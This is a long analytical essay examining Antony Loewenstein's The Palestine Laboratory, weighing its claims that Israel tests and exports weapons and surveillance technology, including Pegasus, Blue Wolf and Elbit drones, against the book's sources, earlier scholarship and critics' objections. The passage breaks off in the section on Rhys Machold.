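# Antony Loewenstein's The Palestine Laboratory and its argument about Israeli security exports

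## The book, its sources and the history of the laboratory idea

Antony Loewenstein, an Australian-German journalist, argues in *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023) that Israel develops and proves weapons, surveillance systems and methods of control on Palestinians living under occupation, then sells them around the world. He says that many of the buyers are repressive governments, and that the trade brings Israel money and political cover for continuing to occupy the West Bank, including East Jerusalem, and the Gaza Strip, which it captured in 1967.

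The Palestine Laboratory combines four claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others. It argues that Israel developed or proved the exported tools on Palestinians, that this record attracts buyers, that many buyers are repressive governments or democracies using the tools against unwanted groups, and that the sales give Israel political cover because customers become less willing to oppose the occupation.

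Loewenstein was born in Australia in 1974. His father's parents had emigrated from Germany and Austria shortly before the Second World War, and many of their relatives died in the Holocaust. He grew up in a secular Jewish home where, as he told his publisher in *Q&A with Antony Loewenstein, author of The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), people "simply expected" support for Israel. By 2023 he had written about the conflict for two decades. He had also lived in East Jerusalem from 2016 to 2020, where he says he often saw the walls, drones and facial recognition systems. He says Israeli actions in the West Bank and Gaza disillusioned him, and he calls Israel a "Jewish supremacist state". In a July 2023 talk, summarised in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Palestine Laboratory*, he went further, arguing that a Jewish state discriminates against non-Jews by definition. He had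 already published *My Israel Question* in 2006 and co-edited the collection *After Zionism* in 2012, so he came to the subject of the arms trade with a settled position on Israel, which he states openly.

Verso, a left-wing London publisher, released Loewenstein's book in hardback on 23 May 2023, and the Australian publisher Scribe released its own edition on 29 May. Interest in the book rose sharply during the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October. On 23 November it won the Walkley Book Award, an Australian journalism prize, although Books+Publishing's *The Palestine Laboratory wins 2023 Walkley Book Award* (2023) notes that several journalists and cartoonists boycotted that year's Walkleys over an oil company's sponsorship. Verso's paperback, published on 1 October 2024, adds a preface, "The Gaza Laboratory". Loewenstein wrote the seven original chapters before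 the war, so they are not evidence of what Israel tested or sold during it.

### The seven chapters

The first chapter of Loewenstein's book, "Selling Weapons to Anybody Who Wants Them", is a history of the arms trade. State-owned Israeli firms were exporting weapons by the mid-1950s, and the Cold War customers in the book include Suharto's Indonesia, Haiti, Paraguay and the Argentine junta. Martin (2023) points out in *What should we think about the Israeli government and companies selling weapons* that some of the recipients were officially hostile to Israel and some had persecuted Jews.

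"September 11 Was Good for Business" covers the boom in demand after the 2001 attacks on the United States. Israeli spokespeople said their country had long known how to fight Islamist violence, and American police chiefs travelled there to learn. In the third chapter, "Preventing an Outbreak of Peace", Loewenstein examines how continuing conflict benefits the industry. Meghar (2025), in *Book Review — The Palestine Laboratory*, takes these two chapters to mean that the War on Terror opened new markets while unending conflict provided continual testing and advertising for the products.

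The next two chapters, "Selling Israeli Occupation to the World" and "The Enduring Appeal of Israeli Domination", deal with governments that model their own surveillance and control on Israel's. Part of what Israel exports here is a set of ideas. Loewenstein borrows the term "politicide" from the Israeli sociologist Baruch Kimmerling to describe the destruction of a people's existence as a social, political and economic entity. He contends that other states want to learn how Israel gets away with it.

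Chapter six, "Israeli Mass Surveillance in the Brain of Your Phone", is about spyware, software that secretly takes data from a phone or computer. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. According to Meghar, the chapter also covers the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave surveillance companies a chance to sell governments more tools for monitoring their populations.

The last chapter, "Social Media Companies Don't Like Palestinians", fits the book's subtitle, *How Israel Exports the Technology of Occupation Around the World*, less well. Loewenstein describes Meta and Twitter removing Palestinian posts at the Israeli government's request, or demoting them so that fewer people see them. In these cases the Israeli government influences how foreign companies control speech, but Israel sells nothing. Loewenstein comes closest to describing an export in a passage on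 the Israeli army's online campaigns during its Gaza operations, which appears in an extract from the book on the Wheeler Centre's website. He writes that the army's media budget paid for at least 70 officers and 2,000 soldiers to design and spread its material, and that other nations could easily copy the approach. But they could copy it without buying anything from Israel. Even if every case in the chapter is accurate, the chapter adds little support for the book's claims about testing and selling.

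### Where the information comes from

Scribe advertised the book as a global investigation that "uncovers secret documents", and judges for the Victorian Premier's Literary Awards praised its exclusive interviews. In the Verso interview, Loewenstein lists a wider range of sources: declassified documents, conversations with Israeli companies and with people their clients had spied on, marketing brochures that he calls secret, and Hebrew press reports that few people outside Israel had seen.

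Loewenstein did his own interviews and drew on what he observed while living in East Jerusalem. One interviewee is Daniel Silberman, an Israeli activist who has pressed for disclosure of Israel's dealings with the Pinochet dictatorship in Chile. Many others study the subject or campaign on it. News Beat, in *The Palestine Laboratory*, lists journalists, scholars, attorneys and human rights groups. They can direct a reporter to evidence, but their conclusions are not independent of the literature he draws on. He says he also found the brochures himself. A brochure is good evidence of how a company wants buyers to see its product, but weaker evidence of how the product performed or why anyone bought it.

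Much of the rest is secondhand. *The Palestine Laboratory and Gaza*, an excerpt that *The Markaz Review* published in December 2023, has thirteen endnotes, all citing work that other people had already published. Four cite articles in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, two cite Kimmerling's book *Politicide*, and two cite the same Australian television interview with the military historian Martin van Creveld. The other five cite Reuters, three websites critical of Israel (Electronic Intifada, Middle East Eye and Mondoweiss) and a right-wing Israeli think tank, the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security. None of the notes cites a brochure, an archive file or an interview that Loewenstein conducted.

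Two of these notes cite secondhand sources. In the excerpt, an Israeli colonel compares a new targeting app, which lets a commander send a target's details to troops in the field, to ordering a pizza by smartphone. The colonel said this to the website Israel Defense, but Loewenstein cites an Electronic Intifada article about it. Loewenstein also quotes an official who told a meeting in 1965 that "transferring the Arabs" would be the basic solution. The record of that meeting is in the Israel State Archives, but his note cites a 2021 *Haaretz* article by Adam Raz, so a reader is relying on Raz's choice of passages.

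Relying on press reports doesn't make the information wrong, and readers can look up a *Haaretz* or Reuters story, unlike an anonymous source. The sample is also only a short passage about Israeli attitudes to separation, and the parts of the book on spyware victims or arms companies presumably rely more on Loewenstein's own interviews. Still, the sample suggests that a good deal of the book gathers and connects existing reporting. Where a claim in the book matches an earlier newspaper story, that story may well be the book's source rather than independent confirmation.

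### How Israel licenses defence exports

Under Israel's Defense Export Control Law of 2007, a company generally needs one licence to market a controlled product to a foreign customer and a second to export it, with exemptions for some products and destinations. Controlled products include missiles, drones and spyware such as Pegasus. An agency within the Defense Ministry issues the licences and consults the Foreign Ministry. The Cold War sales in Loewenstein's first chapter predate the law.

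The same ministry also promotes the trade through its directorate SIBAT, which helps Israeli companies find foreign customers and publishes annual figures for signed contracts. But individual licensing decisions mostly stay secret, and outsiders who challenge them in court may not be able to make the proceedings public. When petitioners tried to stop arms sales to the Philippines under President Rodrigo Duterte, an Israeli court imposed a media blackout on the hearings, according to an article by Itamar Baz listed in +972 Magazine's *Israel's arms sales*. This secrecy partly explains why a book like Loewenstein's depends on old files, brochures and victims' testimony.

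Licensing is also relevant to Loewenstein's claim that NSO Group is private "only in name". The Israeli government had to approve the company's exports, so it shares responsibility for them. But a licence shows only that the government consented to a sale, not that it proposed the sale or asked the customer for anything in return.

### The laboratory idea before 2023

Scribe's description also says the book shows all this "for the first time". The laboratory thesis, the view that Israel uses Palestinian territory to develop and prove security products for export, is older than the book, and its parts have separate histories.

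*Israel's Global Role* (Shahak, 1982) is mainly about the buyers. Israel Shahak, an Israeli professor, drew mainly on the Hebrew press to document Israeli support for the junta in El Salvador, Somoza's Nicaragua, South Africa and the Shah's Iran. The work first appeared in Hebrew in 1981, in five instalments, after the military censor demanded many cuts. At 59 pages it is closer to a pamphlet than to Loewenstein's book, but its subtitle, *Weapons for Repression*, would also fit his first chapter.

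By then, Israeli officials were also using the word "laboratory". MERIP's *Israel the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1983) reported that they were telling Washington that Israel repaid American military aid by serving as a "combat laboratory". An official at Israel Aircraft Industries remarked that American companies and officers were always there "studying our experience". These officials were offering experience of war in general, and the American visitors were learning from it as allies. The occupied territories had no special place in the argument.

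Laboratory metaphors became central after Israel withdrew its settlers and soldiers from Gaza in 2005. In *Creating a Giant Ghetto in Gaza*, the Israeli writer Uri Avnery described the closure of the Strip with heavy irony as a scientific experiment to test whether hunger could make a people submit. Darryl Li, who had worked for the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights in Gaza, analysed the metaphor more fully in *The Gaza Strip as Laboratory* (2006). He wrote that Gaza was a laboratory because Israel kept adjusting its techniques there to gain maximum control over the territory with minimum responsibility for its people. He also saw it as a proving ground for practices that might later spread to the West Bank. He argued that the Strip came closest to the "pure" conditions of an experiment because Israel had taken separation further there than anywhere else.

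Li examined three techniques. Closure meant fencing the territory and forcing movement through a few fortified crossings. Buffer zones were strips of land that the army cleared of houses and farms so that a handful of soldiers could watch them. In the border town of Rafah, the army razed more than 1,600 homes between 2000 and 2005. Airpower allowed control without troops on the ground. During the uprising that began in 2000, Israel carried out about 90 percent of its assassinations in Gaza from the air.

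Li's article supports the idea that Israel tests methods of control on Palestinians, but it offers no evidence that anyone abroad buys them. Apart from a remark that Israel is a global pioneer in drones, Li discusses how Israel itself uses what it learns in Gaza and may repeat the experiment in the West Bank. Later writers share the laboratory image in his title but apply it to arms exports.

The commercial half of the laboratory idea came from *The Lab* (2013), a film in which the Israeli journalist Yotam Feldman interviewed former officers, arms manufacturers and security consultants about how field use raises the value of Israeli products. Qantara's *Palestinians as Guinea Pigs?* observes that such people were not hard to find, and one manufacturer, Israel Weapon Industries, promoted its weapons on its website as tried and tested in battle. In *Wars on Gaza have become part of Israel's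 system of governance*, Feldman told Ilani about a battle management system, a kind of internet for ground forces, made by the defence company Elbit. An industry insider had told him that operational testing of the system in Gaza let Elbit charge more in a deal with Australia a year later. A salesman for Israel Aerospace Industries had told him that operations and assassinations in Gaza lifted sales by tens of percentage points. Both sources are unnamed and had products to sell, and Feldman did not back their claims with contracts or prices in the interview. He did not think that Israel goes to war in Gaza to test systems and make money, only that the consideration "does play a part".

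Feldman also noticed a change in what Israel was selling. When he explained the film's thesis to Yair Klein, an older arms dealer who had sold weapons and training to Colombian militias, Klein had no idea what he was talking about. By 2013, in Feldman's view, Israel offered a whole model for conflict between a state and irregular fighters, which included separation walls, legal experts and specialists in administering a population as well as missiles and drones.

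Jeff Halper, an anthropologist who heads the Israeli Committee Against House Demolitions, turned that observation into a theory in *War Against the People* (2015). He argued that governments everywhere now fight their own populations and migrants as much as foreign armies, and that Israel supplies them with weapons, security systems and methods of "pacification" that it perfected in the occupied territories. *Reading Jeff Halper's 'War Against the People'* (Falk, 2016) summarizes his view that Israel's control of the Palestinians is the basis of its credibility as an exporter, and that Israel benefits from it politically as well as economically. Halper's book already contains most of Loewenstein's argument, and its table of contents, given in a library record of *War against the people*, includes a chapter on domestic policing.

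Loewenstein adds mostly evidence, much of it recent. His spyware chapter covers Pegasus, which Halper could not have treated in the same depth because researchers first publicly identified it in 2016, the year after his book. Loewenstein also makes the claim about political cover more specific than a general "political profit" by contending that Israeli leaders offered NSO Group's tools to governments whose votes they wanted at the United Nations. He also spoke to people affected, and Shir Hever singles out their voices in an endorsement that calls the book the best he has read on the topic. An endorsement is hardly a neutral judgement, but Hever is a political economist who has written his own book on the Israeli security industry.

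The newer book, *The Palestine Laboratory*, has no real counterpart to Halper's theory. Meghar, who studies military industries from a Marxist standpoint, finds its evidence strong but says it lacks an analytical framework to connect weapons testing on Palestinians to the profit motives of arms companies in general.

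## Loewenstein's argument and the cases that support it

Loewenstein's four claims have a clear causal order, though he may lack a theory of the arms industry. He argues that Israelis use what they learn from ruling Palestinians to develop products, and that the products' record of use helps to sell them. The governments that buy them then have a reason not to press Israel to end the occupation, so the testing continues.

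A case can support one of Loewenstein's claims without supporting the others. A drone that the Israeli army first flew over Gaza might sell because it is cheap rather than because of its use there. A dictator might buy Israeli rifles that have nothing to do with Palestinians, and his government might still vote against Israel at the United Nations.

Loewenstein accepts that other countries test weapons in war. In The Electronic Intifada's *How Israel tests weapons on Palestinians*, an interview about the book, he says that the United States did so in Iraq and Afghanistan and that American companies are now doing so in Ukraine. He thinks Israel is different because its occupation has no end, is "down the road" from the people who design the equipment, and has brought little punishment from abroad. In publicity for his 2025 documentary series based on the book, he also argues that no other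 country combines weapons, surveillance and architecture into a whole system for controlling "difficult" populations.

### What "laboratory" means

Loewenstein uses "laboratory" in three senses. Sometimes he means a deliberate trial, in which the army or a company uses a new product on Palestinians to find out whether it works. At other times he means the experience of people who helped run the occupation and later use the skills they gained to build products. He also describes the occupied Palestinian territories as a showroom, where foreign buyers can see a finished product in use. When his publisher asked how the occupation could be both a lab and a showroom, Loewenstein replied that companies develop and test systems in Palestine, then take them to weapons fairs with videos and photos shot there.

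According to Jadaliyya's *Israel's Zombie Economy Part 2*, the word "laboratory" helps the industry because the laboratory model gave Israeli military technology "a scientific aura". The word also makes the accusation sound more precise than it often is. Of the three charges, a deliberate trial is the most serious and the hardest to prove, since it involves the intentions of whoever ordered it. Combat experience is much easier to show, but any army that fights gains some.

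### Testing: from army service to private companies

Loewenstein supports the testing claim mostly by describing how people move from the army into business. Military service is compulsory for most Jewish Israelis, and Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, picks recruits with technical ability. He says their daily work is to watch Palestinians. Their commanders encourage them to improvise, and after leaving the army many of them start or join companies that sell surveillance and phone-hacking tools. Loewenstein's best-known example is NSO Group. He told The Electronic Intifada that all three of its founders were army veterans and that some of the people involved at the start had served in Unit 8200. The state also helped to set up and fund many such start-ups, according to *The Harvard of anti-terrorism*, a largely favourable review of the book in The Conversation.

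Pegasus could fit Loewenstein's laboratory argument even if nobody had ever used it on a Palestinian, because its designers could have learned their skills by spying on Palestinians in the army. Loewenstein himself calls Mexico, NSO Group's first big customer, "almost the key first test case". But Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, also spies on foreign states, including Iran, so its veterans may have learned their skills on other work. Showing that a particular product drew on experience with Palestinians would require knowing what its designers did in the army, which is usually secret.

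Face recognition is more directly connected to the occupation. In Hebron, a West Bank city where Israeli settlers live among Palestinians under army guard, soldiers use a system called Blue Wolf. They photograph Palestinians with a phone app, which compares each face with an army database and displays a colour indicating whether to arrest the person, detain them or let them pass. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the army has a related system called Red Wolf, and that police in East Jerusalem run a camera network with face recognition, Mabat 2000, which sends them live footage from the Old City around the clock.

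With Blue Wolf, Israel is developing a method of control on people who have no say in it. Every photograph also enlarges the database, so ordinary use improves the system. But Blue Wolf belongs to the army and isn't a commercial product. Loewenstein connects it to exports through the companies behind the face recognition at Israeli checkpoints, which he says sell it to "countless other institutions and countries". That would make Hebron a place where Israel gains experience with such technology, and perhaps a trial site for the army, but it doesn't show that anyone has exported Blue Wolf.

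The use of a tear-gas drone called Sea of Tears comes closer to a deliberate trial that led to sales. Israeli forces used it against Palestinians at the 2018 Gaza fence protests, injuring protesters and journalists. In Loewenstein's account, Israeli companies then promoted it as effective for crowd control, and "those drones are now sold globally". By this account, one product was used, promoted and then exported, as the laboratory thesis predicts. But in the interview he does not name the buyers or say whether the police and army regarded the first flights as a test.

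Loewenstein accused Israel of deliberate trials most directly after the book came out. In November 2023 he said that Israel was "live-testing new weapons in Gaza", and Democracy Now! based the headline of *Israel Is Testing New Weapons on Gaza as Arms Dealers Profit* (2023) on the remark. Russek (2023), in *Israel Arms the World's Autocrats—With Weapons Tested on Palestinians*, thinks he was probably referring to Iron Sting, a guided mortar bomb made by Elbit. An army that fires a new bomb in a war certainly learns how it performs, but first use alone doesn't show whether the army fired it for that purpose.

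The book presents less evidence than its title suggests that Israeli companies tested their technologies on Palestinians before exporting them. *Inside the Israeli arms industry* (Labour Hub, 2023), a sympathetic review from the British left, praised the research into the companies' global reach but found "less evidence presented" of this earlier testing. That is a fair description of the cases above, which give good support to the claim that Israelis learned from the occupation but much less to the claim that the products Israel exports were first used on Palestinians.

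### Selling: the Elbit film

A government choosing a drone can't easily tell how it will perform in a war. A record of real operations reduces that uncertainty, so Israeli firms advertise their equipment as "battle-tested". Loewenstein calls the Palestine laboratory "a signature Israeli selling point", in a passage quoted in Leiden University's *Book Review*.

One of Loewenstein's examples comes from Andrew Feinstein, a former South African member of parliament who investigates the arms trade. Elbit advertised a drone to buyers with a promotional film that included footage of air strikes on Palestinians. Feinstein looked into the strike in the film and concluded that it had killed innocent people, including children. He said that no other arms-producing country "would dare show actual footage like that."

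Retellings of the story differ on whether the film made clear that the strike killed children. According to the Leiden University review, a later investigation established this. Russek writes that the film "showed a number of Palestinian children being murdered from above", which would mean that Elbit put the killing of children in an advertisement. If the review is right, the company may not have known whom the strike had killed, or at least buyers could not tell from the film.

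No known press report from the time of the screening settles this, so the identification of the strike depends on Feinstein. He gave a long interview to The Real News in 2018 about how Israel markets its methods in Gaza to autocratic governments, but did not mention the film. In *Precisely Wrong*, Human Rights Watch investigated six Israeli drone strikes in Gaza that killed 29 civilians, eight of them children. Its findings make his account plausible but don't identify the strike that Elbit used.

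Other advertisements are easier to check. PBI-Canada's *Elbit exhibit at CANSEC 2025 highlights Skylark drone* (2025) quotes a 2014 report by the Gazan political scientist Atef Abu Saif, which says that Elbit's small Skylark drone was promoted as "a star" born "in the Gaza skies" after hundreds of flights during Israel's offensive of 2008 and 2009. In 2025 the state-owned company Rafael posted a video of its Spike Firefly, a miniature drone that explodes on its target. The video shows the drone hovering over a ruined neighbourhood in Gaza, finding a person walking down a street and striking. Middle East Eye's *Israeli weapons firm Rafael uses Gaza killing in marketing campaign* describes the person as unarmed. Because anyone could watch the video on Rafael's own accounts, it is better evidence than the Elbit story that an Israeli company has used a killing in Gaza to sell a weapon.

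In such films, sellers use the territories as a showroom. The films show what sellers think will impress buyers, who may have other reasons for choosing a product, but they prove little about where the company developed it. A record of use in the territories can also embarrass a customer. In The Washington Post's *Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war* (2026), an Israeli arms executive named Balshai said that Spain had paused its contract with his company and that other Western European countries had asked for discretion with their orders.

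### Buyers: from Pinochet to the European Union

Loewenstein argues that Israel sells to almost anyone because it believes it has few allies to lose. He quotes a 1985 speech by Yohanah Ramati, a former Israeli politician, who called Israel "a pariah state" and said it "cannot afford to ask questions about ideology". Ramati ruled out only anti-American regimes. Russek recounts that in 2021 Eli Pinko, a former head of Israel's defence export control agency, similarly described a choice between civil rights in another country and "Israel's right to exist".

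Loewenstein tells the story of Chile through Daniel Silberman, the activist mentioned earlier. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship jailed and tortured Silberman's father, who then disappeared. The surviving family escaped to Israel, and it took Silberman a long time to understand that Israel had been arming the regime. The case is strong evidence for the buyers claim, but it has no evident connection with a laboratory in any of the three senses, because nothing in it depends on what Israel had tried or learned among Palestinians.

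In Guatemala in the early 1980s, under the military ruler Efraín Ríos Montt, soldiers used Israeli-made Galil rifles to massacre Indigenous communities, in what Loewenstein calls a genocide. Israeli advisers also worked in the country. In 1983 CBS Evening News reported that the Israeli methods there had been "tried and tested" in the West Bank and Gaza, and members of the Guatemalan right openly called for the "Palestinianization" of the Maya. The case supports the idea of the laboratory as a source of experience, and suggests that some buyers wanted that experience because of where it came from.

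Israel and apartheid South Africa made a secret military agreement in the 1970s. Alon Liel, who headed the Israeli foreign ministry's South Africa desk in the 1980s, said that when the two countries developed things together, "we usually gave the know-how and they gave the money". Loewenstein argues that the partnership also helped Israel build its nuclear arsenal. South Africa was therefore an investor in Israeli weapons as well as a customer, and the arrangement did not require testing them on Palestinians.

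Loewenstein's modern example of the same willingness is Myanmar, whose army drove out much of the Rohingya Muslim minority. Russek writes that Elbit supplied the army, with the Israeli government's approval, and continued to do so after the generals' coup. Like Chile, Myanmar shows whom Israel will sell to, but it doesn't show that the occupation produced the goods.

The democracies in the book mostly use Israeli equipment against migrants. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, watches the Mediterranean with the Heron, an Israel Aerospace Industries drone that the Israeli army had flown over Palestinians for years. Loewenstein cites a US$91 million partnership between the EU, Airbus, Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit for this kind of surveillance. The Heron can fly for up to 24 hours and carries thermal cameras, software that detects moving targets, and equipment that locates mobile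 phones. It sends live video to a control centre in Warsaw, where an operator who sees a suspicious vessel can alert a patrol boat.

The Heron drone can't rescue anyone, and an analyst quoted by The Conversation said that it gives Frontex "the option to let refugees drown", since an operator who sees an overcrowded boat need not hurry to send help. Loewenstein went further, telling the news site Coda Story that the EU had made "a conscious political decision" to let most Black and brown people on the boats drown. The drone's technical abilities cannot prove that accusation about European policy. The Heron does fit the claim that experience in Palestine helps to sell a product. Loewenstein calls that experience "a key selling point" in the EU's case.

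American authorities were flying Elbit's Hermes 450 drone on the US-Mexico border in 2004, and Elbit later built surveillance towers there that affect Native Americans as well as migrants. Loewenstein told Coda Story that the United States chose Elbit for the towers "because they liked what Elbit was doing in Palestine". He rarely says why a particular buyer made its choice, so this statement matters a good deal to his claim that use in Palestine helps sell Israeli technology. But the only support he gives in the interview is that Elbit promotes its work in Palestine as a success. An American procurement document that gave Elbit credit for that work would be much better evidence.

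### Political cover: Pegasus and the Abraham Accords

Loewenstein relies mainly on spyware to support the last claim. He says Benjamin Netanyahu and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, went to unfriendly countries and offered spyware "as a carrot" to those that would criticise Israel less or side with it at the UN. A government that buys the spyware then depends on Israel for maintenance, which gives it a reason to stay quiet.

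Israel could only bargain in this way if it could decide who got the spyware. According to an account quoted by The Conversation, the Defense Ministry has "almost complete control" over NSO Group and can veto its shareholders, owners and operators. That goes well beyond the export licences described earlier, and if the account is accurate, it makes Loewenstein's description of NSO as an arm of the state more persuasive.

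Many different governments acquired Pegasus, including Mexico's. NSO Group showed it to Mexican officials in 2011, and they later credited it with helping to capture the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Mexican authorities also used it on people who had nothing to do with drug gangs, including campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. In *How Palestine Became Israel's Spyware Test-Bed*, Loewenstein (2023) tells the story of Javier Valdez Cárdenas, a journalist who investigated the cartels. Gunmen killed him in 2017, and ten days later someone infected the phone of his widow, Griselda Triana, with Pegasus. She thinks the authorities wanted to learn about his sources or listen to calls about the murder, but nobody has established who was responsible.

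The Togolese activist Farida Nabourema told Loewenstein that she and her colleagues hadn't thought their government capable of such an operation. Ready-made spyware gives a poor state abilities it could not build. This is strong evidence of what buyers gain, and it helps explain why a government might value Israel's goodwill. But neither story shows what Israel received in return.

Saudi Arabia bought NSO's Pegasus spyware with Israeli approval in 2017, although the two countries had no official relations. In 2020 the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain established relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords, which the Trump administration brokered, and Morocco followed. Loewenstein calls the Accords "always an arms deal". In his spyware article, he relies on a New York Times investigation that, by his summary, found that NSO sales played a central role in winning Arab support, including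 in the negotiations. This is good evidence that spyware was part of the bargaining, but it supports a narrower claim than Loewenstein's, because a sale can help bring about an agreement that both sides also want for other reasons.

The Accords also survived the war in Gaza. Loewenstein told the NZ Herald that the Gulf rulers would not cut ties, however angry their people were, because their elites want access to Israel and its technology. The anthropologist Grassiani (2025), in *"Bromancing" at Yad Vashem*, notes that states have used arms to form alliances for decades. Loewenstein argues more specifically that Israel does so to protect the occupation.

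Loewenstein calls the arms industry, and spyware in particular, an "insurance policy" against future political pressure over the occupation, because countries that receive Israeli technology may decide against imposing sanctions. "After all," he asks, "why bite the hand that arms you?" He acknowledges that this doesn't always work, telling The Electronic Intifada that a customer could turn against Israel and that "it has happened".

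Loewenstein has trouble saying what would count as a political return on Israel's security exports. In some interviews he says Israel wants its customers' votes at the United Nations. In others he grants that most countries vote against Israel there, but says this matters little because they do nothing more. If a vote for Israel is evidence of political cover and a vote against it is only rhetoric, UN votes cannot test whether the exports bring Israel that cover. Sanctions, arms embargoes and broken contracts would be a better test, since the customer also gives something up by taking those steps.

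### Politicide and the export of a model

Loewenstein also argues that Israel exports an example of how to rule. In his view, Israel demonstrates what Kimmerling called "politicide", the destruction of a people as a political and social entity. Kimmerling used the word in a 2003 book about Ariel Sharon, then Israel's prime minister. He wrote that the process might include partial or complete ethnic cleansing but did not have to. A people could remain where they are and still lose the institutions, economy and recognition that allow them to act as a people.

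Kimmerling was writing about Israel's own policy. The commercial argument is Loewenstein's. He writes that Kimmerling "could have added" that politicide became "a marketable tool" for governments that wanted to copy Israel's success. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, Loewenstein said that Israel shows the world which weapons to use on Palestinians "but also how to get away with it". In this argument, foreign governments see a policy demonstrated in the territories and admire how few consequences Israel has faced for it.

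Loewenstein separates these admirers from ordinary customers. Mexico, he says, buys spyware because it works and has no wish to become an ethnonationalist state, meaning one that puts a single ethnic or religious group above the rest. He counts India and Hungary among the admirers. India has flown Israeli drones over Kashmir, its only Muslim-majority region. Loewenstein says Indian officials have openly praised Israel's West Bank settlements as a model for moving Hindus into Kashmir, and have noted that nobody stopped Israel. He sees a similar affinity between Netanyahu and Viktor Orbán, who was Hungary's prime minister when the book appeared.

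This kind of admiration is hard to call an export. Loewenstein himself says that India isn't acting as it does because of Israel, and he speaks of "an ideological alignment". Indian nationalists had their own aims in Kashmir long before they praised the settlements, and a government can copy a policy without buying anything. The Indian case supports the more modest claim that Israel's example encourages governments that already want similar policies. Ideological alignment also gives these governments a reason to defend Israel that has nothing to do with spyware, so their friendship is weak evidence that arms sales win Israel diplomatic support.

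Loewenstein argues that the arms trade makes the occupation profitable and easier to sustain, whatever Israel's reasons for beginning it. In *The ongoing appeal of Israel's military industrial complex* (2026), he called it "an exaggeration" to argue that the occupation exists solely to boost defence sales.

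## Objections to the argument and other explanations of the exports

Some of the most useful criticism of Loewenstein comes from writers who share much of his view of the occupation. In *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians*, a review for the London policy institute Chatham House, Zonszein (2023) is persuaded that Israel profits from watching Palestinians. Her employer, the International Crisis Group, has also written that Israel tests surveillance tools in the occupied territories every day. But Zonszein objects to Loewenstein's history, his sourcing and his reasons for singling Israel out.

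Zonszein calls Loewenstein's account of Israel's foreign policy "impressive and succinct" but "at times simplistic". Penguin Random House's page for the book quotes the praise and replaces the reservation with an ellipsis. Zonszein gives no example, which makes her criticism hard to answer. Michael Ruffles was more specific in his review for the Sydney Morning Herald and The Age, which Sabeel Australia reposted as *The book interrogating Israel's military-industrial complex*. He admired the research but wrote that Loewenstein sometimes splices together details from different decades, and that opposing viewpoints "get little oxygen". Ruffles attributes this to too much material rather than cherry-picking, but a reader who sees arms for Pinochet's Chile discussed alongside drones over Gaza may still wrongly take both as products of the laboratory.

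Loewenstein writes that many Palestinians don't know Israel has privatised parts of the occupation, because harassment feels the same whoever does it. Zonszein also objects that he quotes only one Palestinian to support this. More interviews might also have filled a gap in his evidence, since people who cross the same checkpoint every day could say when a new device appeared and how soldiers used it. On his website, Loewenstein called the review "largely positive" with "some pointed criticisms", but he has no known reply to this objection.

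Loewenstein was less happy with Mehul Srivastava's review in the Financial Times. He posted its opening and said he disagreed with many of the criticisms, without saying which. Srivastava begins with Ukraine's request for Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, and jokes that readers of the book would have known not to bother asking, since Israel sells weapons where a sale serves a geopolitical need. Loewenstein himself says Israel refused to sell Ukraine offensive weapons because it did not want to upset Russia while Israel was bombing targets in Syria. So Israel does use arms sales as a tool of diplomacy, but in this case its aim had little to do with protecting the occupation.

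### Whether Israel is different

Zonszein's strongest objection is that an "amoral and opportunistic" foreign policy "hardly distinguishes" Israel from other states. Companies in other countries also sell to repressive governments. Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, points to the Canadian company Sandvine, which provided censorship technology to Belarus and Egypt, and the French firm Nexa, which sold internet surveillance equipment to Libya and Egypt. Neither Canada nor France rules over Palestinians, so a list of repressive customers can't show, on its own, that the occupation explains Israel's sales.

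Loewenstein concedes part of this. He writes that the disappearance of NSO Group "will not remove the demand for tools such as Pegasus" among democracies and dictatorships. Carnegie Endowment (2023) similarly concluded that when governments sanction one spyware supplier, others have enough financial motive to fill the gap. Loewenstein's concession is a difficulty for the claim that use on Palestinians attracts buyers, because a government that would take a rival's spyware as readily as Pegasus probably cares little where the maker learned to break into phones.

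Loewenstein rejects the charge that he singles Israel out. Kevin Foster's review for The Conversation, which Loewenstein quotes on his website, notes that the book also condemns Europe, the United States and Australia. Loewenstein also argues that Israel escapes criticism that China receives for similar conduct. In his interview with Verso, he said the two countries' tools of repression are "little different", and that the West objects to China's because China is now an official enemy.

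Blue Wolf, the Israeli army's face recognition app in the West Bank, resembles a system that Chinese authorities use in Xinjiang. In Human Rights Watch's *Mass Surveillance Fuels Oppression of Uyghurs and Palestinians* (2021), a researcher on China describes Blue Wolf as "eerily familiar". The Xinjiang system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines information from many kinds of sensor.

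The double standard is less clear-cut, because the United States has punished some Israeli surveillance companies while buying from another. It blacklisted NSO Group and another Israeli spyware firm, Candiru, in November 2021, and Loewenstein acknowledges NSO as an exception. But his spyware article also cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that all but one of the 15 US cabinet departments had bought products from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that makes tools for extracting data from phones.

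Loewenstein says that Israeli surveillance technology is "far more ubiquitous around the world than anything China has developed". His best evidence is that 56 of the 75 governments known to have bought spyware or digital forensics tools got them from firms based in or connected to Israel. But this figure leaves out cameras and city-wide monitoring networks, where China is strongest. The two largest makers of surveillance cameras, Hikvision and Dahua, are both Chinese. The 2021 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese companies have supplied "a considerable share" of such exports to abusive regimes. Loewenstein's claim is well supported for phone hacking and forensics, but he offers no comparable figures for surveillance technology as a whole, and for cameras it is very likely wrong.

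The figure of 56 is also weak because it includes customers of Cytrox. Loewenstein describes Cytrox as European-based, although he says that Israel's Defense Ministry approves all the deals. A company operating from Europe may not need an Israeli licence, in which case Israel would have nothing to bargain with.

### Machold and the sellers' own story

Rhys Machold, who teaches at the University of Glasgow, objects to the laboratory idea itself. His article *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis* appeared in Political Geography in 2018, five years before Loewenstein's book. He grants that the thesis has produced "powerful insights", but argues that it has analytical limits and that critics who call Palestine a laboratory reinforce misleading ideas at the core of what he calls Israel's settler colonial project.

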